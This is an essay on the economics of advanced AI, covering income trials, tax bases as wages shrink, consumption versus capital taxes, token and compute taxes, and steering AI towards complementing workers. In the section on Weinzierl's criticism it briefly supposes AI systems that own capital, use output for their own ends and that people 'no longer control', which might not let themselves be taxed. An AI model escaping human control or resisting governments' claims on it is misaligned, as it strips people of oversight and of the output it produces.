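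Neither case tests a world without jobs. Recipients in both could usually find work, so the results show how many chose to work less. If work were scarce, a person who made that choice might free up a job for someone else. Alaska's payment is too small to live on, and the trial's participants knew that theirs would end. Oil wealth funded Alaska's payment and donors funded the trial, so nobody had to raise taxes on a shrinking group of workers. The trial was also too small to affect local rents or wages, which a payment to every adult might do.

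### Countries that import AI

A country without AI companies has few AI profits to tax or share. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model a small economy that buys AI from a foreign supplier. Firms that adopt it cut their costs but send fees abroad, and the workers they replace move into other jobs, pushing down wages there.

Suppose a firm pays a clerk 100 a year, and AI could do the work for 20. Displaced clerks find other jobs at 60. A monopoly supplier can then charge almost 60, because above that price firms would do better to rehire a clerk. If firms pass their savings on to customers, the results are:

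| | AI at a competitive price | AI from a monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Fee paid abroad | 20 | 59 |
| Customers' saving | 80 | 41 |
| Clerk's loss of pay | 40 | 40 |
| Country's overall gain | 40 | 1 |

Athey and Scott Morton call what happens to the clerk "double harm". AI lowers her real wage when it arrives, and market power lowers it again by keeping prices high. Once a firm has automated the work completely, a moderately higher fee for AI raises the firm's prices without bringing her job back.

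The country as a whole can also lose. If the clerk found no work at all, she would lose 100 while customers saved only 41. In the economists' model, the supplier charges for access to AI as well as for its use, and the access charge means fewer firms can afford to enter the market. If a regulator capped only one charge, the supplier would raise the other. Controlling both charges and helping displaced workers move into sectors such as health care could leave the country better off.

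The result depends on market power, and competition currently keeps AI much cheaper than the work it replaces. The main version of the model also leaves out exports, and including them could worsen the outcome for countries that sell call-centre work or other office services abroad.

Athey and Scott Morton add that the assumption of foreign ownership may also fit a country where few people receive the profits of its own AI companies. An American clerk who owns no shares is in much the same position as a clerk abroad. Broad ownership would return some of the profits to her, and a foreign government could do something similar for its citizens by buying AI shares, as Norway can through its sovereign wealth fund. Poor countries rarely have the savings to do this. Anna Yelizarova of the Windfall Trust therefore proposes a "global dividend", according to Project Liberty, but there is no world government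 to collect the money.

### Meaning, and work as a condition

People get more than money from their jobs, so a dividend might not fully replace a job. Stevenson's *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World* distinguishes happiness from meaning. Life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income raises it by about the same amount. Gaining $10,000 would therefore help someone with an income of $20,000 about forty times as much as losing it would hurt someone with an income of $1 million. Sharing AI's profits widely could thus make people much happier on average.

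Higher income does little for meaning. In surveys covering 132 countries, people in poorer countries were more likely to feel that their lives had a purpose, largely because they were more religious. In Japan, volunteering and community life mattered much more than income for *ikigai*, or what makes life worth living. The Ford School's *Stevenson* (2026) concludes that most American workers don't get their sense of meaning from work. Comparisons between countries are weak evidence for this, though, because they can't show what happens to a person who loses a job.

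Stevenson also looks at how machines changed housework. In 1965 American mothers spent 32 hours a week on it, more than mothers and fathers together spent by 2011. Appliances at first raised standards of cleanliness more than they freed time, and many housewives felt that their work had lost its purpose. Women eventually found other roles, but many found them in paid work, which people would lack if jobs became scarce.

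Marinescu, in *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article*, thinks governments can replace income more easily than meaning. Wages give people a reason to do things for others, and she sees no equivalent incentive to garden or join a knitting circle. Stevenson cites a study in which lower-income workers felt more purpose after they retired. Neither retired nor unemployed people work, but retired people keep a respectable place in society. Unemployment might also carry less shame if most people were out of work.

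Governments attach work requirements to benefits partly because they fear idleness. Arkansas tried this in 2018, when it told some adults on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, to report 80 hours of work or similar activity a month. More than 18,000 people lost their cover. Benjamin Sommers and colleagues found no rise in employment, and found that more than 95 percent of the people the rule targeted already met it or should have been exempt. If jobs became scarce, such a rule would be even harsher, because many people would fail to meet it however hard they tried.

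However, an unconditional payment might not survive for long, because Autor and Thompson observe that American lawmakers tend to treat working-age people without jobs as undeserving. Public jobs would avoid this problem but cost much more per person. In the 1990s, the British economist Anthony Atkinson suggested a compromise, a "participation income" for people who work, study, volunteer or care for others. It would reward many of the roles that Stevenson wants society to value more. But officials would have to decide how much of each activity qualifies, such as how many visits to a sick neighbour earn $1,000 a month, and the neighbour might doubt the visitors' motives.

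## Taxes when less income comes from work

Governments need revenue to fund cash payments and better insurance, and most now raise much of it from wages. About three quarters of American federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026). Payroll taxes supply about 36 percent of the total and individual income taxes about 49 percent, with only about a fifth of the income tax coming from business and investment income. American states and cities rely more on sales and property taxes. Income and payroll taxes made up 64 percent of federal, state and local tax revenue combined in 2023, according to a column on Wallstreetcn.

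In Britain, taxes linked to employment bring in over 42 percent of receipts, according to *Why Brookings Gets AI Taxation Wrong* (2026). That is roughly what income tax and National Insurance raise together, so it includes some tax on pensions and savings. Across the OECD's 38 mostly rich member countries in 2023, social security contributions averaged 25.5 percent of revenue, personal income tax 23.7 percent and value-added tax (VAT) just over a fifth (OECD, *Revenue Statistics 2025*, 2025). Reliance on wages has grown recently. Social security contributions rose as a share of GDP in 26 of the 36 countries with data for 2024, according to an OECD release (2025).

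### How much revenue would disappear?

A 30 percent tax on labour income raises revenue equal to 18 percent of national income if workers receive 60 percent of that income, but only 6 percent if they receive 20 percent. The table also includes a 20 percent tax on the rest of national income, which goes to owners of capital.

| Labour share | Revenue from the labour tax | Revenue from both taxes | Labour tax rate needed to raise 18% of output |
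|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 18% of output | 26% of output | 30% |
| 40% | 12% | 24% | 45% |
| 20% | 6% | 22% | 90% |

A government could hardly tax labour at 90 percent, because people would work less. Korinek and Lockwood calculate the limit on what a labour tax can raise as a share of output. The limit is *s* / (1 + *εs*), where *s* is the labour share and *ε* measures how strongly people's hours respond to take-home pay. With a labour share of 20 percent and an *ε* of 0.5, the limit is 18.2 percent of output, reached at a tax rate of 91 percent. The limit approaches zero as the labour share approaches zero.

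The loss is much smaller if the government also taxes capital. In the table, total revenue falls by 4 points instead of 12, because the income that moves from workers to owners is still taxed at 20 percent. Growth also helps, because if the economy triples, 6 percent of the new output is worth as much as 18 percent of the old. But people in a richer country usually want more health care and education, and nurses and teachers expect their pay to keep up.

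*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) estimates these effects for the European Union, where the average tax rate is 37.0 percent on labour and 19.6 percent on capital. The gap between the two rates ranges from about 7 points in the Netherlands and Luxembourg to 29 in Slovakia. In the paper's main scenario, machines take over another 5 percent of tasks in the private sector and 2.5 percent in public services, and output grows by 12 percent. If governments expand public services as much as people want, the deficit rises by 0.87 percent of output, almost entirely because income shifts to capital. If they keep public services fixed, the deficit falls by 1.54 percent of output.

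In this scenario, public services could grow by 7.3 percent without widening the deficit, but people would want them to grow by 11.3 percent. That shortfall would be uncomfortable for a finance minister but not a crisis. The model assumes full employment, so it leaves out the cost of supporting people who lose their jobs. It also describes a far smaller change than a fall in the labour share from 60 to 20 percent. In recent decades the labour share has fallen by only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year, which at the European tax gap costs less than 0.04 percent of output annually.

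The Cato Institute (2026) disputes this whole account, including the claim that the American tax code favours capital over labour. Comparisons of taxes on capital and labour depend on how economists classify income. For example, Bastani and colleagues count everything the self-employed earn as capital income, although much of it is pay for work.

### Normal returns and economic rents

Korinek and Lockwood's advice depends on distinguishing two kinds of profit. The normal return is the minimum investors need to make an investment, given its risk. Economic rent is any profit above that.

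Suppose investors will build a $1 billion data centre only if it earns at least $50 million a year. If it earns $120 million, $50 million is the normal return and $70 million is rent. A 50 percent tax on the rent leaves them with $85 million, so they still build. But a 50 percent tax on all profit would stop investors from building a second data centre expected to earn $55 million, because they would keep only $27.5 million.

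Standard theory therefore recommends taxing rents heavily, whether they come from land, radio spectrum or monopoly. But rents are hard to identify. Suppose ten start-ups each spend $100 million, nine fail, and the tenth is worth $1,050 million. The winner looks very profitable, but the ten investments together earned only 5 percent. A tax on the winner's apparent rent would discourage such risky investments unless the government also compensated the losers, which governments find hard to do.

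The case against taxing normal returns is that it penalises people for waiting to spend. If $100 earns 5 percent a year, it grows to $432 in thirty years. With a 40 percent tax on the return, it grows to $243. The tax reduces what the saver can buy in thirty years by 44 percent but doesn't change what she can buy today, so she has a reason to spend now. Less saving means less investment and, in an ordinary economy, lower wages. Governments can instead redistribute through progressive taxes on earnings, which discourage work but not saving.

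Korinek and Lockwood prove a strong version of this result: replacing a tax on capital income with a higher consumption tax, while adjusting the labour tax, can make some people better off and nobody worse off. Their proof requires that people can borrow freely and that their earning power never changes, neither of which is true of a typical 25-year-old. Some leading tax economists, including Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez, favour taxing capital income today.

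### Stage one: taxing what people spend

In Korinek and Lockwood's first stage, AI takes over work but people still consume most of what the economy produces. Consumption taxes gradually replace labour taxes.

Consumption taxes can do this because they apply to more than wages. Suppose a consumption tax adds 25 percent to every price, so a dollar buys 80 cents' worth of goods. A worker who earns $50,000 and spends it all gets $40,000 of goods, as she would under a 20 percent tax on wages. If she instead saves $100 of her pay for a year at 5 percent, her $105 buys $84 of goods. Under the wage tax, she would have $80 left to save and would also end up with $84, so neither tax reduces her 5 percent return on saving.

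The two taxes differ for someone who already has savings. A retired man with $200,000 in the bank would pay nothing on it under the wage tax. Under the consumption tax, his money would buy only $160,000 of goods, the same effect as a one-time tax of a fifth of his savings when the consumption tax begins.

In general, let *W* be a person's existing wealth, *L* the present value of future earnings and government payments, and *C* the present value of everything the person buys, before tax. With a constant consumption tax *t*, lifetime spending has to satisfy

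(1 + *t*) × *C* = *W* + *L*, so *C* = (*W* + *L*) / (1 + *t*)

A consumption tax at rate *t* reduces what wealth and earnings can buy by the same proportion, *t* / (1 + *t*), which is 20 percent when *t* is 25 percent. A constant consumption tax is therefore equivalent to a labour tax plus a one-time levy on existing wealth, provided the government adjusts its payments to match. The rate has to stay constant because people who expected it to rise would buy early.

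As wages disappear, *L* shrinks and the tax falls mostly on *W*. With no wages at all, Korinek and Lockwood find that a very high consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would bring people's consumption close to equality without discouraging saving. In practice, governments would face evasion at much lower tax rates. People would also do more for themselves, such as washing dishes by hand because dishwashers had become too expensive. The economic loss from these distortions rises roughly with the square of the tax rate, so doubling the rate roughly quadruples the loss. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore consider taxing easily monitored digital services more heavily than goods that sell well on the black market.

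American taxes come to about 25 percent of GDP and consumption is about two-thirds of GDP, so a single consumption tax would need a rate of 37.5 percent to replace them all. The highest standard VAT rate in the European Union is Hungary's 27 percent. Paying every adult $12,000 a year, at a cost of a tenth of GDP, would add another 15 percentage points to the required consumption tax rate.

### Stage two: harvesting AI capital

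In the second stage, AI systems produce most of the output and use most of it to build more data centres and power plants. A consumption tax raises little revenue because people buy only a small part of what the economy makes. The same could happen under human ownership if a few owners already had everything they wanted and reinvested the rest of their income.

Korinek and Lockwood compare the government's problem to harvesting a growing forest. Let *K* be the AI's capital, and suppose it multiplies by *G* each year after the AI has used some output for its own purposes. The government takes a share *τ* and people live on it. They consume *τGK* in the first year, and (1 − *τ*)*GK* is left to grow. After *n* years, their consumption is

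*τGK* × [(1 − *τ*)*G*]ⁿ

Suppose each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's welfare, so that welfare follows the logarithm of consumption. Suppose also that people give each year a weight of *β* times the year before. Adding up all the years, the part of welfare that depends on the tax is

ln *τ* / (1 − *β*) + *β* ln(1 − *τ*) / (1 − *β*)²

The first term is the gain from taking a larger share every year. The second is the loss from slower growth, which accumulates. Welfare is highest when a slightly higher tax adds as much to the first term as it subtracts from the second:

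1 / *τ* = *β* / [(1 − *β*)(1 − *τ*)], which gives *τ* = 1 − *β*

If people discount the future by 4 percent a year, *β* is 0.96 and the best tax is 4 percent. The next table shows what people would receive if the AI started with 100 units of capital that grew by 20 percent a year before tax.

| Yearly tax | First year | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.4 | 12 | 311 |
| 4% | 4.8 | 20 | 335 |
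| 10% | 12.0 | 26 | 121 |

The 10 percent tax pays more at first but falls behind the 4 percent tax after about 15 years. The 2 percent tax eventually pays the most, but only after 34 years, which is too late for people this impatient.

The 4 percent tax applies to the whole stock of capital each year, like a wealth tax, so in the first year it takes 4.8 of the 20 units of growth, or about a quarter.

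The result needs strong assumptions:

- The AI owns all the capital, and people have no income except the tax revenue.
- People get nothing from what the AI spends on itself, and the government can't tax that spending.
- The AI spends the same share of output whatever the tax rate, and doesn't hide its capital or move it.
- The government keeps one rate forever and can collect it.
- Welfare follows the logarithm of consumption.

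Changing only the last of these makes a big difference. If people care more about keeping consumption even over time, and growth is 20 percent, Korinek and Lockwood's best rate rises to about 11 percent. The discount rate matters just as much. If it were 1 percent, the tax would also be 1 percent, and a government that counted future people almost equally with the living would collect almost nothing. The 4 percent figure is best read as an illustration of the trade-off, not as a recommended tax rate.

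### Sorting the proposals

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes ranging from those on the water data centres use to those on companies' windfall profits. Korinek and Lockwood sort the best-known ideas by whether they fall on final use, productive equipment or rents.

| Tax | What it falls on | When they would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Token tax | Text, images and video that AI produces for consumers | Stage one, with business use exempt |
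| Robot-service tax | Services such as robotic cleaning or personal care | Stage one |
| Digital-service tax | Consumers' subscriptions and online purchases | Stage one |
| Compute tax | Computing hardware | Mainly stage two |
| Robot tax | Owning or operating robots | Mainly stage two |
| Rent tax | Land, spectrum, unique data, monopoly profits | Throughout |

A column on TaxProf Blog explains that, with the exemption for businesses, the government would tax someone who uses ChatGPT to write a love letter but not someone who uses it for an advertising campaign. Without the exemption, the tax would accumulate along the supply chain. An advertising agency would pay it on its AI, and a shoe company would pay it again through the agency's bill. A shoe company that did its own advertising would gain an advantage for no good reason. VAT systems already solve this by refunding the tax that businesses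 pay.

The exemption also means that an insurer could replace 500 clerks with AI and pay no token tax. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) adopts Korinek and Lockwood's first stage as its framework, but many politicians want a token tax because it would fall on employers that automate. A tax can be meant to change what companies build or to raise revenue, and these are different purposes. Gordon and Patel complain in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* that lawmakers have started choosing taxes before deciding what they are for.

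Tokens and robots are also hard to define. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former head of the Congressional Budget Office, asked "What counts as one robot?" in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). A fixed charge per token is also a larger share of the price when prices fall. A tax of $1 per million tokens adds 10 percent to a price of $10 but doubles a price of $1. A tax set as a percentage of the price avoids this problem, but it raises nothing from the many people who use free chatbots.

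Korinek and Lockwood are most critical of early taxes on compute, which they say would be "like taxing steel during the industrial revolution". This advice suits AI companies, and Korinek had an unpaid seat on Anthropic's advisory council when he gave it. But the underlying theory dates from the 1970s, and it still allows some taxes on the industry. If a chipmaker has a monopoly, the government can tax its excess profit without discouraging anyone from building a data centre.

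The theory also doesn't support subsidising AI hardware. American companies can often deduct the cost of equipment faster than it wears out, and deduct the interest on the loan that paid for it. Together, these deductions can push the effective tax on a new investment below zero. Senator Wyden has proposed limiting tax benefits for new data centres and adding an excise tax on them. Korinek and Lockwood's reasoning supports limiting the benefits, but it supports the excise tax only if the tax charges data centres for harm they do to their neighbours.

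### Weinzierl's criticism

In his comment on the paper, Weinzierl agrees that consumption taxes will probably have to rise but doubts that this would be very disruptive, since most rich countries already have VAT. Even in the United States, people can deduct many kinds of saving from their taxable income, so for most households the income tax already works rather like a consumption tax. If AI makes the economy enormously productive, fairly low tax rates could also raise a lot of revenue.

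Korinek and Lockwood seem to have accepted part of this. In their September 2025 conference slides, they treated capital taxes as something to avoid in today's economy, but in their January 2026 paper they give these taxes a supporting role. They also credit Weinzierl with the observation that existing tax systems may be fairly well placed.

Weinzierl thinks displaced workers are the bigger problem, and he would rather subsidise work than give everyone a basic income. The subsidies could pay people for activities they find meaningful but that earn little today. Korinek and Lockwood reply that tying payments to work makes sense only if work has benefits that people overlook when deciding whether to work, such as social ties, political stability or a structure for the day. Otherwise people should decide for themselves. If market wages fell close to zero, Weinzierl's subsidy would be hard to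 distinguish from a basic income that people receive only if they work.

Weinzierl also argues that taxes help to make an economic system legitimate. Most countries tax dividends, capital gains and corporate profits even though standard theory advises against taxing the normal return. He suspects that voters accept some lost investment in exchange for a system that seems fair, and that they would insist on fairness even more if AI made a few owners very rich. Korinek and Lockwood's model doesn't include legitimacy, so it can't be used to test his claim, and its "optimal" rates leave out something that voters care about.

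His sharpest question is why, in the second stage, an AI would let people tax it if they no longer control it. The harvesting model assumes that the government can collect the tax. The version with a few human owners is less vulnerable to this objection, but those owners would have great political influence and a strong incentive to use it against the tax.

### Poorer households

A consumption tax takes a larger share of income from poor people than from rich people, because poor people spend nearly all their income. If the tax adds 25 percent to prices, a household that earns $25,000 and spends all of it, including the tax, pays $5,000 in tax, or 20 percent of its income. A household that earns $500,000 and spends $200,000 pays $40,000, or 8 percent.

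Korinek and Lockwood would fix this by considering the tax together with the spending it funds. If the government sent each household $7,500, the first would end up $1,000 better off, even after paying tax on spending it, and the second would end up $32,500 worse off. They also suggest a progressive consumption tax, which would charge rising rates on income minus net saving. The richer household would pay a higher rate on its $200,000 of spending.

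These answers are sound as long as the payments continue. A government could pass the tax and later cut the payments, leaving poor families worse off than under an income tax. Pensioners have a separate complaint, because they paid income tax while earning and would pay tax again when they spent their savings. Public pensions that rise with prices would protect those who have little else.

### Should capital pay sooner?

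Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Korinek and Lockwood. They expect AI software to become so abundant that physical equipment, including computers and robots, limits growth and earns almost all the income. A token tax would reduce inequality for a while, but its base would shrink towards zero. In their view, only policies aimed at capital, such as capital taxes that fund a basic income, would have a lasting effect.

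Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in December 2025 that advanced robots undermine the usual argument against taxing capital. A tax on machines normally hurts workers, because workers with fewer machines produce and earn less. If machines replace workers instead of equipping them, the tax no longer lowers their pay in this way.

The tax would still discourage investment, and Korinek and Lockwood can reply that a consumption tax reaches the same owners without doing so. But it reaches them only if they spend. Someone with $100 billion who spends $100 million a year would pay $20 million under the 25 percent tax, or 0.02 percent of the fortune. That doesn't matter in the model, where wealth is useful only for consumption, now or later. In reality, a family can keep a fortune for generations and use it to buy companies, newspapers and political influence.

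Korinek and Lockwood find that some tax on capital income is best even in stage one if evasion or politics limits the consumption tax. If officials can't tell rents from normal returns, the best rate on both together is higher still. Most governments face both problems, so the model supports more taxation of capital than Korinek and Lockwood's recommendations suggest.

In the model in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), taxing AI becomes worthwhile once office workers start to consider switching to manual jobs, which could happen soon.

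### Firms and profits that move abroad

Companies find it hard to escape a consumption tax by moving, because their customers stay where they are. They can much more easily avoid capital taxes by booking profits in a tax haven or building their next data centre elsewhere, and Growiec and colleagues accept that such taxes would often need international cooperation.

But consumption taxes don't fully protect countries that import AI. In one version of their model, Bastani and colleagues assume that foreigners supply all the extra capital. The deficit then grows even if the government keeps public services fixed, because the profits go to people who spend them abroad. A digital-service tax raises some revenue from foreign companies' local sales, although customers may pay for it through higher prices.

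Taxing foreign technology companies can also provoke retaliation. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, a day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Korinek and Lockwood hope that the countries leading in AI will coordinate their tax rules. But those countries have little reason to be generous, because they are home to the companies that importing countries want to tax.

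### How would a government know?

Korinek and Lockwood don't say what would mark the start of either stage. In January 2026 they wrote that the first was "potentially already beginning". The American labour share has since reached a record low, but modest productivity growth makes it doubtful that AI is the main cause.

A falling share of output going to human consumption should be a sign of the second stage. But an ordinary investment boom also lowers that share, and Chinese households consume only about 40 percent of their country's output even without autonomous AI. Officials would also need to know whether companies were building data centres to serve paying customers or mainly to make more AI, and the companies themselves might not be sure.

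The uncertainty does little harm in stage one. A consumption tax closely resembles a wage tax for most workers, so a country that switched too early would lose little. Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel* (Tax Foundation), opposes special taxes on AI but thinks moving towards consumption taxes is justified whatever happens. Switching late might not be disastrous either. Australia published its plan for a national goods and services tax in August 1998 and was collecting it by July 2000. The United States would also need a new tax, since it has no federal VAT.

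Mistakes about stage two would do more harm. Taxing AI capital heavily too early would discourage investment that still benefited workers and consumers, and waiting too long might leave its owners powerful enough to block the tax. Korinek and Lockwood suggest basing the harvesting tax on corporate income tax, which already applies to legal entities that aren't people. Governments would have to remove deductions that now shelter the normal return from tax, and tax what an AI company accumulates as well as the profit it reports. They could start measuring that accumulation well before they taxed it.

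## Steering AI towards complementing workers

Taxes also affect which technologies companies build and buy. Some economists want governments to use this influence to steer AI towards uses that make workers more productive and away from uses that replace them. Unlike insurance and transfers, which would help people live with the effects of AI, steering would change the AI that companies produce. The July 2026 statement calls for steering, which is partly why Noah Smith refused to sign it.

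### Complements and substitutes

A tool substitutes for labour in a task if it reduces the labour employers need for that task. It complements labour if it makes an extra hour of work on the task more valuable. For a whole job, a tool is a substitute if employers want fewer workers at the current wage, and a complement if they want more. AI complements labour across the economy if it raises total demand for labour.

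A tool that substitutes for workers in one task can still complement them overall by raising demand for their job. Suppose a radiologist spends 20 minutes on each scan, ten reading the image and ten writing the report and talking to other doctors. If AI takes over the reading, each scan needs only ten minutes of her time, and a hospital that orders the same number of scans needs half as many radiologists. But scans may become so cheap and quick that the hospital orders more of them. If it orders twice as many, it needs the same number of radiologists as before, and if it orders two and a half times as many, it needs 25 percent more.

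Something similar happened to pilots, as Brynjolfsson (2022) points out in *The Turing Trap*. Jet engines let each pilot carry passengers much further in an hour, but people flew so much more that airlines employed more pilots.

### Helping workers can lower their pay

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills more valuable. They sort technologies into five types: those that make workers faster, improve existing machines, automate tasks, let less expert people do expert work, and create new tasks. They consider only the last type unambiguously pro-worker. Fibre-optic cables and computer networks, for example, gave electricians new things to install and maintain.

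Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the differences with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics. The first guides untrained people through repairs, so airlines no longer have to pay for trained mechanics. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose difficult faults, but it also lets beginners compete with veterans. The third teaches aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft, and because hardly anyone does that work yet, no existing worker loses out. They admit that tools like the third may be rare.

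An AI assistant that makes everyone faster can lower wages. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) show in *Steering Technological Progress* that the effect on wages depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and machines. The next table applies their formula to an economy in which labour and machines start out equally important.

| | Wages if each hour of work achieves twice as much | Wages if each machine achieves twice as much |
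|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of 0.5 | Down 11% | Up 78% |
| Elasticity of 2 | Up 71% | Up 21% |

When the elasticity of substitution between workers and machines is 0.5, a shortage of machines limits output. Doubling what workers can do is then like doubling the number of drivers without buying any trucks, so each hour of driving is worth less. Better trucks would make drivers scarcer and their time worth more. Korinek and Stiglitz consider an elasticity below 1 more plausible, so their model supports improving machines at the tasks they already do. That is different from building machines that take over new tasks, although developers may not know in advance which kind they are building.

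### Why companies might automate too much

The case for steering AI starts with the costs of automation that employers don't bear. Suppose a firm pays a worker $55,000 for a job that a machine could do for $50,000, and she could produce and earn only $40,000 elsewhere. If the firm buys the machine, it gains $5,000 and she loses $15,000. The country is $10,000 poorer, because it has spent $50,000 on a machine to free a worker who adds $40,000 somewhere else. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms target tasks like this one for automation, where workers earn more than they could elsewhere.

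This argument is stronger than the usual one because preventing the automation in the example raises output. As *Inefficient Automation* (2022) explains, many economists who would tax automation for the sake of equality assume that automation is efficient and that the government is willing to give up some output. Employers also ignore the harm that job losses do to families and towns. Brynjolfsson links these losses to alcoholism, crime and opioid abuse.

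Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that America taxed labour at 25.5 to 33.5 percent. It taxed software and equipment at about 10 percent in the 2010s and about 5 percent after the 2017 tax reform. Suppose a worker will do a job for $42,000 after tax, and the owner of a machine that could do the same job needs $50,000 after tax. With a 30 percent tax on labour and a 5 percent tax on the machine, the worker costs an employer $60,000 and the machine about $52,600. The employer chooses the machine, even though the worker would be cheaper without taxes.

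The last step is about what researchers try to build. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing machine intelligence by whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation, and Brynjolfsson thinks imitation has been the field's goal ever since. Professors like to ask students to copy a human ability, because people have already shown that the ability is possible and useful. Managers like replacing one task at a time because they can easily measure the saving. Acemoglu and colleagues go further and call the pursuit of machines that exceed all human abilities an ideology.

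Brynjolfsson thinks imitating workers also produces less value than complementing them. He imagines that the ancient Greeks had automated all their work, from herding sheep to bloodletting. They would have had unlimited leisure and clay pots, but nothing like modern medicine. The example is less convincing for the AI that companies now hope to build, because machines that could imitate scientists might invent new medicine.

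His argument about power doesn't have this weakness. People whose work nobody needs have little leverage if the owners of the machines later decide to share less. He calls being stuck without power or a way to improve one's position the Turing Trap. This risk gives governments a reason to prefer wages to transfers even when both provide the same income.

### When steering beats a transfer

Korinek and Stiglitz find that if a government could move money from owners to workers at no cost, it should leave technology alone, let output grow as large as possible and share it out. Steering becomes worthwhile when transfers are costly or politically limited.

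Their model of automation shows how much steering might cost. Let *K* be the amount of capital, *L* the amount of labour and *A* the share of tasks that machines do. Output is

Y = (*K* / *A*)^*A* × (*L* / (1 − *A*))^(1 − *A*)

and workers receive the share 1 − *A* of it. With 40 units of capital and 60 of labour, firms left to themselves automate 40 percent of tasks, which gives the highest output.

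| Tasks automated | Output | Workers' income | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 30% | 97.9 | 68.5 | 29.4 |
| 20% | 91.3 | 73.0 | 18.3 |
| 10% | 79.7 | 71.8 | 8.0 |
| None | 60 | 60 | 0 |

When automation is reduced from 40 to 30 percent, owners lose 10.6 and workers gain 8.5, so about a fifth of what owners lose is wasted. Ordinary taxes and benefits would be better if they wasted less than that. Reducing automation further, from 30 to 20 percent, wastes about three-fifths of what owners lose. If the government goes much further, workers' earnings fall too, and with no machines they earn exactly what they would have earned without steering.

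The model therefore supports mild steering, mainly in countries with poor safety nets. It probably understates the cost of steering, because it holds the amount of capital fixed, whereas owners who earned less would invest less.

### Steering and slowing down

The June 2026 framework from Brookings separates steering from other responses to AI's effect on work.

| Term | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
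| Brakes | Buy time by slowing the automation of jobs | An Illinois law of 2025 against using AI in place of mental health professionals |
| Steers | Influence the choices of employers and workers | Government purchases of AI that supports staff |
| Buffers | Reduce harm to people who lose work or income | Unemployment insurance |
| Shifts | Change the role of paid work or who owns the gains | A shorter working week, public wealth funds |

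Brakes apply only to automation. The Illinois law, for example, protects therapists' jobs but gives nobody a reason to build tools that would make therapists better at their work. In practice, brakes and steers overlap. Brookings counts New York bills that would tax companies for replacing workers as early steers, though such a tax mostly works as a brake. It also counts encouraging people to train for less vulnerable occupations, such as nursing, as a steer, though this changes workers' plans rather than the technology.

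Acemoglu and colleagues list nine policies, and others have suggested more. The main ones differ in how much officials would have to know.

| Instrument | How it would act | What officials have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Evening out taxes on labour and equipment | Removes a tax reason for replacing people | The effective tax rates |
| Public research money | Pays for tools that companies neglect | Which research is likely to help workers |
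| Procurement | Creates a market for such tools | Which products help staff |
| Worker voice | Gives employees influence over how their firm uses AI | Who speaks for the workers |
| Limits on automation | Keep a person in certain roles | Which roles need a person |

Procurement could have the most influence in health care and education. Government insurance programmes paid 43 percent of America's $4.9 trillion health bill in 2023, and public money covers 92 percent of spending on schools. Governments can use this power to spread a technology quickly. After Congress introduced payments and penalties in 2009 to get hospitals to adopt electronic health records, the share that had them rose from about 10 percent to nearly all in less than a decade. But many doctors complain that these systems added to their paperwork.

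Research funding is a weaker policy tool. The federal government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024, which Acemoglu and colleagues consider enough to make a difference. The Digitalist editors put that at less than 2 percent of annual private investment in AI. Federal money would have the most effect where companies spend little, such as research on how people and AI work together. Some combinations of people and AI perform worse than either alone.

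Giving workers a say in how AI is introduced draws on their knowledge of the job. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors but went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, because only AI threatened the skill that studios paid them for. In *Workers must have a seat at the AI bargaining table* (Hoffman, Kinder and Puentes 2025), Christy Hoffman, who heads the global union federation UNI, wants employers to commit to notifying and consulting workers before they introduce AI. But just under 6 percent of American private-sector workers belong to a union, and Brookings found that the jobs most exposed to AI are the least likely to be unionised.

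Existing workers may also use a say over AI to keep others out of their field. Acemoglu and colleagues want looser licensing rules so that, for example, nurse practitioners with AI tools can do more of what doctors do. The American Medical Association has resisted such changes to licensing for decades. A government that gave doctors more say over AI would probably find it harder to let nurses use it.

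### Smith's two objections

In the essay that DeLong republished, Smith argues that steering is basically impossible because nobody knows at the time of an invention whether it will replace or complement workers. The more general the technology, the less its inventor can know. James Watt could not have predicted most uses of steam power, let alone whether it would create more jobs than it destroyed.

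Radiologists, whom Geoffrey Hinton wrongly expected AI to replace within a few years, are Smith's best example. Deena Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that American radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025, and that radiologists' average income was $520,000, 48 percent higher than in 2015. Consumer prices rose about 36 percent over the same period, so the real gain was modest.

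Hinton was wrong partly because he treated one task as the whole job. Brynjolfsson had pointed out in 2022 that radiologists have 26 other tasks, such as comforting patients and planning care with other doctors, so a better forecast was possible. But nobody could have predicted from those tasks how many more scans hospitals would order, and AI could still learn to do more of them. Hinton's forecast is a counterexample to Korinek and Stiglitz's suggestion that innovators may be the people best placed to predict how their inventions will affect workers.

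Smith also expects that a panel of experts in charge of steering AI would reward and punish inventions more or less at random, which would add uncertainty to research without protecting workers. He doubts that Acemoglu would choose any better than the inventors, and says many later studies contradicted Acemoglu's finding that firms that buy robots hire fewer people.

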